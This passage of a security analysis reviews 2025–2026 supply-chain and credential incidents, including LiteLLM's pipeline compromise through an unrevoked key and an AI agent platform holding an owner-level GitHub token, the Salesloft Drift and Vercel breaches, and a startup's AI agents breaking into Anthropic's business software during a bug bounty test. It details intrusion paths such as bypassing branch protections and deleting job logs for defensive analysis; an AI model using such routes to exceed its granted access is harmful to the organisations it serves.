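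The stolen code also contained one credential that still worked, for an Amazon notification service, but it could only send messages to a single channel. Someone tried it on 17 August and gained no further access. At least one person was therefore searching the code for credentials a month before the code appeared on the forum.

The leak also revealed how many reports CrowdSec requires before it adds an address to its shared list. Revocation can't undo that, but CrowdSec says it often changes these thresholds and can do so again. Changing them is far easier than renaming or moving systems.

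### Different links, different remedies

Better certificate rotation after Axios would not have kept the TanStack malware out of OpenAI. OpenAI had already replaced the only certificate known to be at risk, and the replacement was at risk within weeks. To prevent the May incident, OpenAI needed to fix the weakness on every device that installed packages, or keep unprotected devices from reaching anything valuable. The two employees' devices could open repositories that held signing certificates. Moving the certificates elsewhere, or giving the new settings first to people with that access, would have limited the damage even with the rollout unfinished.

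Once the malware had taken CrowdSec's token, no installer setting could help. The company then had 11 days in which it could have protected its code by cancelling the token. CrowdSec says it checked its developers' machines and found them clean, but the token had come from the laptop of someone who no longer worked there. The company needed to start from a list of every credential that could open its repositories, including those of people who had left.

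Jen Waltz of the IT services firm Imajenative, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026), recommends revoking a departing engineer's tokens and keys directly and closing the account last. She would still allow someone extra time to finish work, but with an expiry date that the system enforces. An expiry date before 22 May would have protected CrowdSec even if nobody there knew about the TanStack compromise.

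After TanStack, OpenAI needed both to rotate credentials, to prevent a later theft like CrowdSec's, and to finish rolling out its hardening measures, to keep out the next malicious package. It could not count on a long gap between attacks. In August a related worm infected more than 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In September Aikido found an already documented version of the Shai-Hulud malware in four new npm releases that had got past the registry's malware scanning, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

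## LiteLLM again, October 2026: a leaked key that was removed from view but not revoked

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own build pipeline published a malicious version of its AI gateway, the company's second compromise in seven months. After the first, in March, LiteLLM had rebuilt the pipeline to prevent another attack of the same kind. The October intruder instead used a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May and then removed from view but never revoked.

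### What LiteLLM changed after March

In March, attackers had taken a long-lived publishing token from LiteLLM's pipeline through the malicious Trivy scanner and used it to upload their own packages. Six days later, LiteLLM launched a new pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

- Security scans and tests run in isolated environments, away from publishing credentials.
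- Testing and releasing happen in separate code repositories.
- The pipeline no longer keeps a long-lived credential for publishing to PyPI.
- Once LiteLLM has published a Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway) under a version number, nobody can attach that number to different software.
- LiteLLM signs every image, so that users can "independently verify they came from us".

These were sensible changes, and either isolated scans or short-lived publishing credentials would probably have stopped the March attack.

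LiteLLM also hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway. By early April, LiteLLM had fixed a critical flaw that let an attacker take over another user's session, but only if the operator had turned on an optional login method. It had also fixed two less severe flaws that outside researchers reported, one of which let anyone with a valid key change the gateway's settings. A new bug bounty programme offered $1,500 to $3,000 for a way to compromise LiteLLM's supply chain. A criminal would probably pay far more, but the bounty attracted honest researchers, and by the end of April one of them had reported another flaw in how the gateway checked keys.

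The audit covered the gateway that customers run. The October intruder got in through an internal tool for running AI agents, and LiteLLM has not described any outside review of that tool.

### The key LiteLLM published in May

The agent platform was an experimental system whose AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's repositories. According to Jensen and Wang, a configuration file containing the master key to one copy of the platform was added to a public repository on 27 May. LiteLLM announced the tool in that repository six days later, so staff were probably preparing it for release at the time.

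They noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the change that had added the file, and recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked. But nobody revoked the master key, and Jensen and Wang do not explain why.

Overwriting a change removes it from a project's visible history, but GitHub can keep the old version at its original address. Jensen and Wang link to the overwritten file in their October report, which suggests that GitHub was still serving it almost five months later. Anyone who had copied the key or saved the address in May could have used the key later. LiteLLM has not said when or how the intruder found the key.

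The intruder used the key on 10 October, 136 days after LiteLLM published it. Revoking it before then would have kept the intruder out. The platform also seems to have accepted the key from outside the company's network, so limiting where people could connect from might have stopped the intruder even with the key still valid.

LiteLLM had correctly identified the key as dangerous, whereas Cloudflare and Grafana Labs had each missed exposed credentials. But LiteLLM removed the key from view without revoking it. It would have caught the mistake if someone had tried to log in with the key and closed the task only after the system refused.

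The October compromise depended on the May leak. Jensen and Wang trace the intruder's entry to the master key, and LiteLLM reports no other leak that could have exposed the key. This is the victim's own account, but LiteLLM had finished investigating how the intruder worked and had little reason to invent such an embarrassing explanation.

LiteLLM at first thought the intruder had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also focused on stolen GitHub tokens. The tokens did matter, but they came from the agent platform and the automated jobs behind it. If LiteLLM had secured only the gateway and its logs, the master key would still have worked.

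Nothing published suggests that the October intruder used anything stolen in March, and LiteLLM has not identified the intruder. The only known link between the two compromises is that LiteLLM failed both times to revoke an exposed credential promptly. Its publishing token still worked in March, days after Aqua had told Trivy's users to replace exposed credentials, and the master key still worked months after LiteLLM had marked it for revocation.

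### An agent's token with an owner's rights

The platform's agents needed permission only to read certain repositories and file pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else reviews before they take effect. LiteLLM had instead given the platform an unrestricted OAuth token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. Anyone with the token could read and change every repository in the organisation and switch off the rules that protected them.

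GitHub usually asks owners to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes. It does not ask when someone uses a token like LiteLLM's, which GitHub's command-line tool issues after the user has passed the two-factor check. The owner's two-factor login therefore did not protect the account from someone who had copied the token.

Developers often take this shortcut in experiments. A logged-in developer already has a working token, while a separate account with narrow permissions takes time to set up, and the agent may fail until someone gets the permissions right. But an agent that works in the background, like a build pipeline, needs credentials that work with nobody present, so anyone who breaks into the platform can use them too.

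Misuse was also harder to spot because the token was in the owner's name. GitHub would have attributed anything the agents or the intruder did with it to the owner. A service account used only by the agents would have stood out if it had started changing security settings. In September, LiteLLM had advertised features that keep access and audit records "tied to the right caller" when several teams share an agent.

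According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), two automated jobs started on 10 October within about a minute of each other, and minutes later the intruder deleted the records of both. The jobs collected the secrets that LiteLLM's repositories made available to its pipelines, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The March hardening had removed the long-lived credential for publishing to PyPI, but automated jobs could still access personal tokens like these.

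The intruder also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more. Jensen and Wang say the main targets were keys for AI providers, which can be used for LLMjacking.

### From stolen tokens to a published release

With three people's tokens, the intruder could propose a change under one name and approve it under another, so that it looked like normal work. They first tried this on the repository that publishes releases, proposing that it fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. This failed because very few people could approve changes there.

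This safeguard worked, which is a strong argument for limiting what agents' tokens can do. If the token could only have submitted proposals, the intruder would probably have got no further on this route. An agent that proposes code may also be able to trigger automated jobs with access to secrets, so LiteLLM would still have needed to keep those secrets away from jobs that ran unreviewed code.

But the intruder had the owner's token and used it to switch off the restrictions and make the change directly. The release pipeline then fetched its code from a lookalike repository that the intruder controlled.

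The last remaining rule normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it, because it wanted to publish more often for a while and add bug fixes to older versions. The intruder had tokens for two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

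| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The intruder overrides the restrictions and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes Docker images |
| 11:53 | The intruder deletes records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
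| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious releases |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines its copy |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

The relaxed rule may have made little difference. Jensen and Wang point out that an organisation owner could have relaxed or removed it anyway. They think the intruder used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. Keeping the office device in the process would have forced the intruder to make another conspicuous change, which might have alerted someone. But the intruder had already made one such change that morning, and LiteLLM has not reported that anyone noticed.

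The intruder had held the owner's token for 11 days and published within days of the change to the approval rule. With access to every repository, the intruder might have noticed the new rule and taken advantage of it, but LiteLLM has not said so, and the timing could be a coincidence. The push for more frequent releases would also have made an unexpected version look less odd. Version 1.107.0 had a plausible number in the sequence of weekly releases, but it came out on a Wednesday, when LiteLLM was publishing those releases on Saturdays.

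In its first notice, LiteLLM said the intruder had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". The controls were separate but not independent, because the organisation owner's token could override the restrictions and, as Jensen and Wang concede, the approval rule. An approval rule can constrain an owner's account only if that account can't change the rule.

### What the signature proved

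Before October, LiteLLM signed all its Docker images with one stored key, and its *Verify Docker Image Signature* explained how to check an image against that key.

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious release. A user who ran the recommended check on 21 October would therefore probably have seen it pass, since nobody had tampered with the image after it left the pipeline. The signature could not show that the pipeline had fetched the right code or that anyone had reviewed it. Like the TanStack attackers in May, the intruder used the genuine pipeline and did not need to forge anything.

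The rule against reusing version numbers on Docker images didn't help either, because it prevents an attacker from replacing an existing version, and version 1.107.0 was new. Many customers also request an image by a general label such as "latest", which is supposed to point to a new image after each release. According to PyTorchKR, three such labels pointed to the malicious image. One was a label that LiteLLM had deprecated but kept updating so that existing installations would keep working.

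LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November it has used *keyless signing*, which doesn't rely on a stored key. Each time the release pipeline runs, it proves its identity to an outside service and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. It signs the release with a temporary key and then discards the key. The instructions reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) tell users to check that the certificate names the specific automated job that publishes LiteLLM's releases.

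With keyless signing, an intruder can't copy a key and use it months later to sign malicious software from somewhere else. This especially helps a company that has just had to assume all its secrets were stolen. But it probably would not have prevented the October release. The intruder ran the genuine release job after changing where it got its code, so the certificate would still have named the right job.

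A signature made on the office device might have worked better. If users had refused any image without it, changing GitHub's settings would not have been enough to produce a release they would accept. The person holding the device would still have had to check what the pipeline had built before signing it, and LiteLLM could have published only when that person was available. The company had recently stopped using the device because it wanted to publish faster.

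### What happened to users

The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and on Docker for slightly over two and a half hours. The pipeline published it at about 4:40 a.m. California time. Jensen and Wang say the Docker images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to them. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41, so the warning about the images was public for almost 40 minutes before they were removed.

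The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official images. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline published the malicious images, so customers who had been safe in March because they ran the official images were now at risk. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were safe.

According to Socket, the malware stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. Microsoft found that it ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. PyTorchKR advises affected users to delete the malicious file before installing a clean version, because installing over the infected one may leave the file behind.

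Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. That is well below PyPI's figure of more than 119,000 for March. As in March, the download count doesn't measure the number of victims.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could use. PyPI had quarantined the package less than three hours earlier. An engineer who learned of the quarantine as it began would have had only that long to work out which machines had installed the package and replace every credential those machines could reach, which many companies could not do in a day. A company that waited even 24 hours before installing new packages would at least have avoided the copy on PyPI.

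No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release when Martin's article appeared on 26 October, but five days is too short for that to be reassuring. Mercor confirmed its breach about a week after the March releases, while CrowdSec took almost four months to discover that its code had been stolen. The attempts on Amazon accounts show that some stolen credentials reached the attacker. Testing which models an account can use does not show that anyone then ran them.

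### What LiteLLM did next

LiteLLM locked its public registries to prevent further releases. Once it suspected that the intruder had taken over GitHub accounts, it removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was confident the intruder had not touched. It then assumed that the intruder had copied every credential the company owned.

Removing everyone at once was much closer to atomic rotation than Aqua's gradual replacement of Trivy's credentials in March. An intruder holding three people's tokens could not use one to regain access through another, because all three people had lost access to the organisation. Jensen and Wang believe they traced every token the intruder could have reached, but the company decided to revoke all its tokens anyway, across every internal system and vendor platform. This was the right decision, because one overlooked key had caused the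 incident. The interruption was also fairly short, and by 23 October LiteLLM was confident it could safely publish a new version that day.

A week later, LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which explains why the March hardening did not prevent the second compromise and what the company would do differently. The root-cause report already explains much of this. LiteLLM had protected the path the March attackers used, from a scanner to a publishing token, but an experimental tool held an owner's token that could change the pipeline itself. Jensen and Wang call the incident "a strong illustration of the risks" of failing to rotate an exposed key.

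In the first week of November, LiteLLM moved its scheduled releases from Saturdays to Tuesday mornings (*Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, 2026). More staff should be at work then to notice and withdraw a bad release, although an attacker who controls the pipeline can publish at another time. The company also began a one-month trial of a long-term support version, which should let customers install new releases less often. On 23 November it announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped harden its software and that more fixes were coming.

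LiteLLM also changed how it distributes urgent fixes. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that AI agents can now turn a public security fix into a working attack before users have time to upgrade. LiteLLM will therefore release fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations first, through a private registry that opened on 12 November, and publish them for everyone later.

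This addresses a different danger from the one that affected LiteLLM in October. Waiting before installing a new version protects users against a malicious release, but exposes them for longer to a flaw that attackers already know about. Private distribution eases this trade-off for organisations that can use the registry, since they can install the fix before the flaw becomes public. Everyone else still has to choose between the two risks. The unpublished fixes will also be valuable to intruders, and in October an intruder with the owner's token could read every repository LiteLLM had on GitHub.

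## Business software vendors, 2025 and 2026: Salesloft, Vercel and Anthropic

LiteLLM's users let the malware in by installing it. Companies also give outsiders access without installing anything, by connecting sales, support and analytics tools to the systems that hold their customer records, email and internal messages. In August 2025 intruders used one of these tools to copy data from Cloudflare and many other companies. Intruders used another tool to get into the hosting company Vercel in April 2026, and in October a security startup got into parts of Anthropic through its business software.

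### How one vendor comes to hold access to many customers

Suppose a company adds a chat assistant to its website to talk to potential buyers, and wants those conversations to appear in its Salesforce customer database. An administrator approves a connection between the assistant and the database, and Salesforce issues an OAuth token to the assistant's vendor. The assistant can then read and change records by presenting the token, without anyone logging in.

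The vendor keeps this token alongside the tokens of all its other customers. An intruder who copies them can pose as the assistant at all of those companies. Like the Trivy scanner, the assistant normally reads a lot of data, so bulk copying is harder to notice. Trend Micro notes that in the Vercel incident, trust between connected applications let the attackers get around the defences at the edge of the company's network.

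One advantage of central control is that Salesforce, which issues the tokens for its own databases, can cancel every token a vendor holds at once, without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. This is close to atomic rotation, and it works even if the vendor does not yet know how the intruder got in.

### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including a chat assistant called Drift. In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). As with Trivy, many more were potentially exposed. Google's researchers, who call the intruders UNC6395, knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* lists Google, Cloudflare and the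 security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among the major customers affected.

The token theft began with an earlier intrusion. SecurityWeek reported that Salesloft said on 7 September that hackers had broken into its GitHub account six months earlier, and that no weakness in Drift itself had caused the campaign. Mandiant, which investigated, found that the intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025. During that time the intruder downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs.

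A guest user gives an intruder a separate way back in, like the fake employee account that the Cloudflare intruder created in 2023. Workflows can be more dangerous, because projects often give them access to secrets. The intruder at LiteLLM in October 2026 used such automated jobs to collect tokens. Salesloft has not said what the workflows in its account did.

The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* quotes Salesloft as saying that investigators found evidence only of limited reconnaissance by the intruder in the Salesloft application's separate environment.

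CyberScoop pointed out that, as of September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered the GitHub account or moved from there to Drift's cloud. The downloaded code may have contained a cloud credential, or a workflow may have exposed one. Salesloft says the GitHub intrusion made the later theft possible, and Mandiant investigated both, so the theft probably depended on the intrusion. Drift's connection to its customers' losses is much clearer, because the tokens used to open their databases came from Drift.

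Security Affairs reports that the intrusion went undetected for six months. That matches the time from March to Salesloft's announcement, although the misuse of the tokens was public by late August. Salesloft had several months to spot an unfamiliar guest user before any customer lost data. A regular check of who had access to its code might have revealed that user.

### Searching customer records for more credentials

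The intruders wanted more than sales data. According to Particle.news' *Salesloft Traces Drift Data-Theft Campaign to March GitHub Breach*, they copied support cases and searched for credentials and other secrets. They also used stolen tokens to get into a few Google Workspace accounts, which hold a company's email and documents.

Support cases are a good place to look for working keys. When a service fails, the customer often pastes log files and settings into the case to help the support engineer, and sometimes includes a key. Few customers remember doing so months later, and the case stays in the database after it closes.

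Cloudflare searched the text of its stolen support cases and found 104 tokens for its own services. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. A small business that had never heard of Drift or Salesloft could therefore have lost a working credential because it once asked Cloudflare for help, and it would have depended on Cloudflare to tell it.

Cloudflare could revoke those tokens because it had issued them, but not credentials for other companies' systems, such as a database password a customer had pasted into a support case. It therefore also told customers to treat anything they had shared through its support system as compromised. A breach of support records is slow to clean up because the company that lost the records can find the exposed credentials, but many other companies have to cancel them.

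### Did the Gainsight breach grow out of Drift's?

In November 2025 Salesforce warned of unusual activity involving applications made by Gainsight, whose software helps companies track their existing customers. The activity might have given outsiders access to some customers' data through Gainsight's connection to Salesforce, the company said. Salesforce cancelled all tokens for Gainsight's applications and said it had no indication of a flaw in its own platform. Google's researchers counted more than 200 Salesforce databases that might have been affected, while Gainsight's chief executive said he knew of only a handful of customers whose data the intruders had reached.

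The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and told journalists that it had broken into Gainsight using secrets stolen in the Drift campaign.

Part of this claim is well supported. Gainsight had been a Drift customer and disclosed in September that the intruders had taken some of its Salesforce data, including text from support cases. The intruders had searched such data for credentials, and a working one could have given access to Gainsight's systems two months later. Both intrusions also went through a vendor's connection to its customers' databases.

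Neither Salesforce nor Gainsight confirmed at the time that the November intruder had used credentials or anything else from the September disclosure. It was also uncertain whether ShinyHunters had carried out the Drift thefts. The group had claimed those too, but Google's researchers said in August that they had seen no compelling evidence connecting it to UNC6395. An extortion group also benefits from saying that one breach led to another, because every victim of the first then has to worry that it will be next.

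A link from Drift to Gainsight is therefore plausible, and perhaps more likely than not, but the direct evidence for it comes from the attackers. Gainsight's login records could show whether the intruder got in with a credential from the stolen support cases, which would be better evidence.

That same month, an intruder exported data from Mixpanel, a company that measures how people use websites. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some people who used OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI reported that no conversations, passwords or keys were exposed. It removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using it altogether. This kept Mixpanel from collecting more data, but attackers could still use the stolen names and email addresses for phishing, and OpenAI warned its users to expect it.

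### Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its incident began with Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. Vercel (2026) describes the attacker's path in four steps:

1. The attacker compromised Context.ai, whose application had OAuth access to its users' Google accounts.
2. Through that access, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel.
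3. The Google account gave the attacker access to the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

An *environment variable* is a setting that a program reads when it runs. Developers commonly store database passwords and keys for AI providers in these settings. Vercel's customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value later. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked. If an AI developer had stored a provider's key in an unmarked variable, the theft could lead to LLMjacking.

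According to SANS, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all customers' environment variables in storage. As at LastPass, encryption did not help once the intruder could decrypt the data. The label mattered more than the encryption, but each customer had to know about the feature and choose it. Vercel has since said it is introducing stronger defaults.

The company told affected customers to rotate their credentials immediately. It also warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, because the stolen credentials would still work.

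Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and publishes packages on npm. If the attacker had stolen and used a publishing credential, Vercel's users could have received malware, as TanStack's users did a month later. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and Socket, and reported that nobody had tampered with them.

Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April. A few days later, a wider search of its logs found a small number of additional accounts that the attacker had compromised, as well as some customer accounts with signs of an unrelated compromise. Vercel says the unrelated compromises do not appear to have started on its systems or to be evidence of an earlier incident there. A password leaked from a customer's own laptop would produce the same signs. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*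 described this second group in its headline as "a separate, prior breach", which readers could easily take to mean an earlier breach of Vercel.

Vercel called the attacker highly sophisticated because of the attacker's speed and detailed knowledge of Vercel's product interfaces. A breached company has some incentive to describe its attacker this way. Vercel's customers use many of those interfaces too, so the attacker could have learned about them without earlier access to the company. The attacker also got in through an ordinary connection between an employee's work account and an outside tool.

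### Was there an older infection behind Context.ai?

Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai but does not explain how the attacker got into Context.ai. Trend Micro traces it further, to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, malware that copies passwords and login cookies saved on a computer. TechNadu reports that Hudson Rock found intelligence about a Context.ai employee with sensitive access.

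Hudson Rock collects the records that this kind of malware sends to criminals. Such a record is good evidence that someone stole an employee's credentials, and when. It doesn't show that Vercel's attacker obtained those credentials, or that the credentials still worked. Because criminals often sell these records, many people may have had them. Vercel's attacker may also have got into Context.ai another way.

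Trend Micro also revised the dates in its account. An earlier version put the start of the intrusion around June 2024, which would have ruled out an infection in February 2026 as the cause. The later version removes this contradiction and leaves a plausible gap of about two months between the infection and Vercel's disclosure.

The Context.ai compromise was almost certainly necessary for the Vercel breach. Vercel has the logs from its own systems, worked with Mandiant, and reports no other route. The infection was probably necessary for the Context.ai compromise, but this inference rests on timing and the kind of access the employee had. Context.ai's access logs would be the best test of it.

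Vercel also believes the compromise of the Google application may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. It published the application's identifier so that other companies could check whether their employees had connected it. This was useful because a security team may not know about an AI tool that one employee started using on their own, and Context.ai would not have listed that employee's company as a business customer.

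### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

The October 2026 incident at Anthropic differed from the others because the people who got in were security researchers. Cathedral, a startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was testing Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, which allows outsiders to look for flaws and report them. Cathedral says its AI agents found a way into sensitive internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales.

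凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on the Washington Post's reporting, gives the fullest description of what each side says:

| Material | Reached? | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details | Yes | Cathedral |
| Slack messages about advanced AI models | Yes | Cathedral |
| Limited parts of the sales, HR and IT systems | Yes | Anthropic |
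| Some customers' and partners' business contacts, and basic user account records | Yes | Anthropic |
| Customers' messages to Claude and its replies | No | Anthropic |
| Code for AI systems, and model weights | No | Anthropic |

The two lists of what Cathedral reached are compatible, since transcripts and salaries would normally be in the systems Anthropic names. Only Anthropic has said that the weights and code were safe, but Cathedral had every reason to announce it if its agents had reached them, and no such claim appears in any account of its draft report.

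Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the commercial tools (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) says the agents had run for less than 12 hours when they gained access. Both statements can be true if Cathedral counted only the hours that its successful agents ran, or if people made the earlier attempts. The shorter figure shows how quickly the agents broke through the commercial software, not how long it would take to break into Anthropic from scratch. The failed attempts are modest evidence that Anthropic's own software was harder to attack.

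Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. Anthropic also says it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it. It also told federal officials and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. Cathedral notified the vendors too. Neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has named them, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

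### The dispute over rules and significance

Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. This doesn't fully address Anthropic's complaint, because a tester could read very little data and still fail to disclose some of what it did.

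The accusation about disclosure is the more serious one in practice. A company relies on what a tester discloses to work out what to repair and which credentials to replace. If the disclosure is incomplete, the company has to reconstruct the rest from its own logs, as it would after a criminal break-in. The public accounts don't specify which actions Cathedral allegedly left out, so outsiders can't judge whether the accusation is fair.

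In its draft report, Cathedral describes a severe gap between new attack abilities and the defences around the country's most vulnerable technology. It argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says this exaggerates the implications for national security.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have a stake in the argument. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses, has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic has an interest in making the breach sound small. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. The official was not neutral either, because the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic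 since early 2026 and was working with Cathedral on simulated AI conflicts.

The most useful outside opinion is from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition and former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory. The Washington Post asked him to review Cathedral's report, and he concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He called the risk from connecting outside applications to a company's systems a huge and hard problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Cognition competes with Anthropic in coding tools, although Stamos's criticism is mild and he applies much of it to the whole industry.

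Stamos's view fits the evidence better than either company's. Cathedral did not show that an intruder could get from the sales and HR systems to the model weights, and the separation between them appears to have held. But the material it reached could help with a later attack. The Cloudflare intruder looked for internal documents and the Drift intruders for credentials, and Slack messages about unreleased models could contain both. A criminal with the same access would have had no reason to report it or to keep their access to a minimum.

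An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had already criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software while handling dangerous technology. Anthropic could reduce that reliance by building its own payroll and sales systems, but these would have their own flaws and fewer outsiders checking them. It would be cheaper to keep discussions of unreleased models out of widely connected tools.

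### Is this a repeated weakness at Anthropic?

No earlier breach is known to have led to Cathedral's access. The agents found flaws in the software, and there is no sign that they used leaked credentials or information from the Mercor breach. The remaining question is whether Anthropic had failed to close a gap that the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview exposed in April.

In a broad sense it had, because outsiders got in through a supplier both times. But nearly every incident since Trivy involved a supplier, so that description is too loose to be very useful. OpenAI's Axios and TanStack incidents are a better standard for comparison, because a single control, a minimum release age, would have stopped both.

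No known control would have stopped both incidents at Anthropic. A list of approved users might have kept out the Mythos Preview group but would not have fixed flaws in sales software, and fixing those flaws would not have affected the contractor's login that the group reportedly used. On present evidence, the October incident was not strictly a repeat of the same weakness. Still, Anthropic had good reason after April to review every supplier with access to its systems, and judging by Stamos's criticism, any such review was incomplete.

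Details that neither company has released could change this assessment. If Cathedral's agents logged in to the business software with a valid but ordinary account, and the software didn't check what that account was allowed to see, the security gap would closely resemble the one reported in April.

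## How fast leaked credentials are used and how long they keep working

The key that LiteLLM published by mistake still worked after 136 days, and one organisation's credentials from the March thefts still worked in August. Surveys suggest neither case was unusual. Most companies that run these surveys sell protection against the problem they measure, so their samples and methods need scrutiny.

### Keys that still work years after a leak

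GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found 28.65 million new ones in public code added to GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 1.28 million of them were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

GitGuardian also retests credentials it found in earlier years. Of those it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. It reports that 66% of the credentials found in 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those found in 2024 and 77% of those found in 2025.

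Owners who revoke a leaked key tend to do it early. Almost a quarter of the 2025 credentials had stopped working within about a year, but the share of 2022 credentials that still worked fell by only about six percentage points during 2025. At that pace, half of the 2022 keys that still work today would still work in 2033.

These figures probably overstate the problem at a company with a security team. Public GitHub has many hobby projects and test accounts, and an owner may knowingly not bother to revoke a worthless key. GitGuardian rates about 10% of working secrets as low-impact. It can retest keys only for services that let it check them, and it doesn't say how many it retested.

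Many owners had probably received a warning, because GitGuardian automatically emails people who publish a secret. It sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. GitGuardian and Google also studied leaked private keys, some of which protected working websites. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about the keys, and fewer than 10% replied. The researchers then contacted the authorities that issue website certificates, which revoked all the affected certificates. Issuers can revoke credentials when the owner won't, as Salesforce did when it cancelled Gainsight's tokens.

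GitGuardian also analysed data that an earlier version of the Shai-Hulud worm had stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 (11%) still worked, or about one for every two machines. That percentage is far below the 64% for the 2022 group because that group contains only credentials that worked when GitGuardian found them, while the worm copied anything that looked like a secret, including expired ones.

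### Exposed keys at AI companies

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from late 2025, found verified leaks at 65% of the companies in the Forbes AI 50, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub. The list covers prominent private AI companies, including Anthropic. Wiz sells cloud security, including tools for finding such leaks.

Wiz searched more thoroughly than most scanners do, checking old versions of files, deleted copies of projects, logs from automated jobs and employees' personal repositories. One company had a leak even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. A single verified secret put a company in the 65%, so the figure shows how common leaks are but not how serious they are.

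Some of the leaks Wiz found were serious. A token in a deleted copy of an unnamed company's code gave access to about 1,000 private models, and keys belonging to the company's employees exposed training data. Wiz doesn't report that anyone misused these credentials. Almost half of its warnings to companies didn't reach them or got no reply, but some firms, including LangChain and ElevenLabs, fixed their leaks promptly.

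### Third parties and stolen credentials in breaches

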